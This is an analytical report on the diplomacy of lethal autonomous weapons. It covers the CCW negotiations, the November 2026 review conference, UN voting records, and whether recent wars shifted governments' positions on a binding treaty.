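The ICRC's fullest assessment concerned the July draft, which it called "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It also asked states to ban weapons that target people and to restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. It said states must not remove certain provisions, including the prohibition based on a weapon's effects and the requirements of predictability and reliability. The adopted text includes neither of the requested additions and omits much of what the ICRC wanted kept. When states adopted it, the ICRC again called for binding rules against unpredictable weapons and those designed to use force directly against people, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). Human Rights Watch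 considers even the weakened version a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That is plausible, since negotiators can restore deleted paragraphs, but they would need the agreement of the governments that had just refused them.

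## Whether the wars changed governments' positions

Russia and the United States, which Human Rights Watch blames for weakening the September text, were already blocking a treaty in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The wars since then have given treaty supporters more examples to cite and may have added to their number, but there is little evidence that they changed the position of any government that was blocking a treaty. The clearest shift is in the American vote at the United Nations, which went from yes in 2023 to no in 2025, and the new administration in Washington is a better explanation for that than the wars.

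### From the first talks to the 2023 mandate

In 2019, five years after their first meeting, the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

The parties then failed to agree to start negotiations at their review conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch counted 40 states in favour of new law, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. It held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for the failure, and The Japan Times also named Japan. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The conference agreed only to hold ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

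In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group a more specific task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group completed the task in September 2026.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went to the next review conference proposing to negotiate a binding treaty, which they hoped to finish within a year. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding instrument. The European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but did not insist on a particular legal form, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, the news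 aggregator Head Topics reported in *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Switzerland had said in September that it could accept such a mixture.

The conference stalled before noon on its first day, Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, sent delegates into closed consultations, but six hours later they still had no solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

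Delegates continued the talks in informal meetings. On Thursday Russia demanded changes to the draft report, some of them in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The procedural disputes left no time to review how the parties were implementing the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegates shouted at the president because several states outside the convention could not attend the negotiations.

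Russia and the United States both opposed a commitment to binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian Russia had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. Russia's foreign ministry called restrictions "premature". The American delegation said Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control at their meetings that week, but would not commit to a treaty. Israel had voted in October against a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

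The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028. The expert group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. This postponed the main question the conference had met to decide. The UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

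The expert group's task has become more ambitious, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now an instrument. But a government could agree to each step without giving up any weapon, because it can still block the final text in 2028.

### How governments voted in New York

Decisions by consensus reveal little about how many governments favour a treaty, because one objection blocks a decision just as fifty would. The UN General Assembly holds recorded votes on its autonomous weapons resolutions, which are non-binding. All 193 members can vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and again some weeks later in the plenary. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The 2024 and 2025 results appear in lists kept by the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, including *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and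 Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Voted against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia (committee) | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (plenary) | Completion of the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
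| 2026 | 163–5–9 | No result by 5 December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (committee) | Negotiations on rules |

Small differences between these totals mean little, because delegations often miss one of the votes. In 2024 the resolution received five more votes in favour in the plenary than in the committee. The additional votes came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

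Support in the committee was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2023, despite two more years of fighting in Gaza and a new war in Iran. But about 85% of UN members had voted yes in 2023, so support had little room to grow. The requests also became more demanding, from a report in 2023 to negotiations in 2026, so a government that voted yes both times may still have changed its position.

### Which governments moved

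The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but warned against starting talks that would compete with the expert group (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). It voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions. Its fullest explanation from 2025 concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported a year earlier. The delegation objected to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and American "warfighters", according to Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It also said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, linked the change to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

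India moved the other way, voting no in 2023 and yes in 2025. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right place for talks. India's vote has probably changed more than its position, since in September 2026 it still asked for more deliberation and did not call for negotiations.

Israel abstained in 2023 and first voted no in 2025, the same year as the United States. By then its army had faced two years of criticism over AI targeting in Gaza, which may have given Israel its own reasons to vote no. But the two countries also voted together that year against resolutions on military AI and on an arms race in space, which suggests that Israel was partly following the United States. North Korea switched from abstaining to voting no in 2024.

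Argentina and Nicaragua were among the 40 states that wanted new law in 2021, but both abstained in the 2025 plenary vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina's government changed in December 2023, and in 2025 Argentina alone joined the United States and Israel in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Argentina's shift on autonomous weapons, like the American one, fits a wider change in foreign policy.

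Poland is the government most likely to have changed its position because of a war. It neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it in committee, but it abstained in the 2025 plenary vote. Poland borders both Russia and Ukraine, and that autumn it defended its withdrawal from the landmine treaty by citing the need for a "credible defense posture". It may have reasoned the same way about autonomous weapons.

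Several other governments softened their positions. Mali and Niger voted no in 2023, and Syria and the United Arab Emirates abstained. At the 2025 plenary, each of the four either voted yes or did not vote. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

### Whether delegates cited the wars

When the parties discussed the next mandate in September 2026, none of the first thirteen governments to speak named Ukraine, Gaza or Iran, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria said that technology was advancing too rapidly to wait any longer. South Africa mentioned military spending and geopolitical tension, and concluded that governments should negotiate rather than retreat. Brazil's delegate came closer to mentioning the wars at the November conference, saying that armies were already using these weapons.

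Campaigners openly cite the wars in arguing for a treaty. According to *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* in Arms Control Today, Stop Killer Robots argued in 2024 that Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza had shown the "devastating and unacceptable harm" that automation can cause. A year later, the group also cited Ukraine. But much of its evidence from Gaza concerned software that suggests targets, and the treaty it wants might not cover such software.

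The delegates' silence is weak evidence that the wars did not influence them. Diplomats who need Russia's consent have good reason not to bring up Ukraine, and the chair gave them fewer chances to do so. According to Reaching Critical Will, he planned to skip the general debate at the March 2026 session and go straight to the text, and he urged delegations not to suggest new ideas.

However, governments cite wars to publicly justify changes in position. The five countries that left the landmine treaty gave reasons such as Russia's aggression against Ukraine and changes in their security. But the American explanation in 2025 was about sovereignty and innovation.

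### Whether positions shifted after particular events

If the wars changed governments' positions, some shifts should have come soon after specific events. The earliest test is the March 2021 UN report on the Kargu-2 in Libya. Reuters wrote that the report had given the talks new urgency, but the conference that December still failed.

The invasion of Ukraine fits the idea better. Forty states supported new law in December 2021, and 70 joined a statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in autumn 2022. These numbers are not directly comparable, because joining a statement commits a government to less than calling for a treaty does. Stop Killer Robots (2023) counts the statement as a step towards the first resolution. By 2026 the campaign counted 130 states in favour of binding rules. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states had met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and jointly called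 for a binding instrument. That meeting may explain more of the growth than the war does, although the war could have made governments more willing to attend.

The war in Gaza began less than four weeks before the committee's first vote, and three fewer states voted in favour a year later.

The war on Iran can't explain the American reversal, because the United States first voted no on 6 November 2025, before it began its air campaign on 28 February 2026. After the campaign, the resolution received seven more votes in committee than in 2025, even though it was more demanding. The increase may reflect some added urgency, but changes in attendance alone have produced differences of that size.

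### What explains the changes better

The United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons along with its votes on many unrelated resolutions. In 2025 it forced votes on resolutions about disarmament and development, and about environmental standards in arms control, which had recently passed without a vote. It was the only country to vote against a resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty, as it had in 2020 during Trump's first term. It also rejected passages on gender and the UN's development goals in many texts, as its *Explanation of vote* shows.

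The pattern continued in October 2026, when the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on illegal trade in small arms, with 178 states in favour. The committee had passed that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). A new administration that distrusts UN rules would explain this pattern, whereas battlefield experience with drones would not.

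The change of administration explains the vote but not American opposition to a treaty, since the Biden administration also resisted binding rules, both in 2021 and when it voted yes in 2023. If a later administration returned to supporting the other resolutions but still voted against the one on autonomous weapons, military interest in these weapons would become the more likely reason for that vote.

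More than 100 states wanted new law, but the November mandate was weak because the conference decides by consensus. The conference might have ended the same way even if the wars had persuaded every government except Russia's, so its result is a poor measure of how many governments had changed their positions.

Governments reached the September agreement more because of how the text was drafted than because their positions had changed. The expert group's chair, In den Bosch, built his draft from governments' own proposals and kept it non-binding, as his mandate allowed. The United States and Russia could therefore accept the text and still oppose a treaty two months later.

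### Ukraine and the protocol

Ukraine, which relies on drones more than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or could accept a protocol in November, LB.ua reported, citing The Guardian. The Guardian listed European and NATO members, China and Iran as supportive of or open to a protocol, but reported in the same article that Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye opposed a binding law, so its list is a rough guide. France, at least, had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

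Ukraine's openness to talks makes sense because its stated policy is that a person chooses the target, and the September definition excludes drones that have only target lock. A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so Ukraine could help write one and then stay out. Ukraine also hopes to join the European Union, which wanted an ambitious mandate. It risked nothing by agreeing to the talks as long as Russia blocked them.

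Ukraine's reported position shows that a country can depend on drones for its survival and still consider international rules. But Ukraine has also reportedly tested area search, and it is unclear whether it would give that up. Negotiators would learn more by asking Ukraine to accept a limit on flight time or a ban on targeting people.

The reports about China and Iran need similar caution. Both countries had abstained a month earlier on the resolution calling for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Iran might want rules after an American campaign that relied on AI to find targets, but it had also abstained in 2023, complaining that that year's resolution did not clearly define autonomous weapons.

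### Two ways to read the record

Treaty supporters can argue that the wars have turned a speculative danger into a present one. In 2021 a diplomat could dismiss the Libyan case as unproven, but the wreck from Zaporizhzhia contained readable code. Support for binding rules has roughly tripled since then, by campaigners' counts, and 163 governments voted for negotiations in October 2026. On this reading, most governments are ready to negotiate a treaty, and the others can block one only because of the consensus rule.

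On a pessimistic reading, the wars have given the states that matter most more to lose by accepting limits. Russian and Ukrainian commanders want drones that work without a communications link, and American planners expect future battles to be too fast for people. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that if governments waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). South Korea, Japan and Türkiye, which all develop military AI, reportedly prefer a non-binding agreement.

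The two readings are compatible, because they mostly describe different governments. The first better explains the growing number of supporters, though campaigning and regional meetings also contributed. The second plausibly explains why the powers keep refusing, but not why they first refused, since that was before the invasion. Russia was more obstructive in November than in September, when it had promised to work constructively on a new mandate. A wish to avoid criticism over Ukraine might explain the change, but the evidence for that motive comes from Russia's opponents.

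### A treaty outside the convention

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one without Russia's consent, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A willing government could invite others to a conference, or the General Assembly could vote to convene one, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Panama and Stop Killer Robots have both pointed to the CCW clause that lets a majority of states call a conference. But under that clause, states adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus. Russia might therefore be able to block a new protocol even if it couldn't prevent the conference.

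An independent treaty could be quicker and stricter. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear treaties, told The Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. They could include a ban on targeting people, which the September text lacks, and cover police forces, which the CCW doesn't. They could also guarantee places for the observers Russia tried to exclude. If 100 countries agreed not to buy autonomous drones that target people, even manufacturers in countries that hadn't joined would lose customers.

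The main drawback is that the treaty would probably bind few of the armies closest to using such drones. Russia could keep launching self-guiding Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia without breaking any promise. The nuclear ban treaty is a discouraging precedent, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Treaty supporters can reply that a CCW protocol has the same weakness. But the major military powers would at least have helped write a protocol, and might find it harder to dismiss.

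Some supporters of binding rules oppose moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate, but it warned in September that such a move would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also want to avoid competing sets of rules. If the most committed governments put their effort into a separate treaty, the CCW talks could lose the delegations that press hardest for limits.

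In 2021 a campaigner expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to start negotiations outside the UN. Five years later both were still working through the CCW, and its new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028. The delay is harmful if armies widely adopt area search in the meantime. But the two governments could prepare now by drafting a treaty text and finding a conference host. The threat of a separate treaty might then give Russia and the United States some reason to compromise, since both say they want the talks to stay in the CCW.
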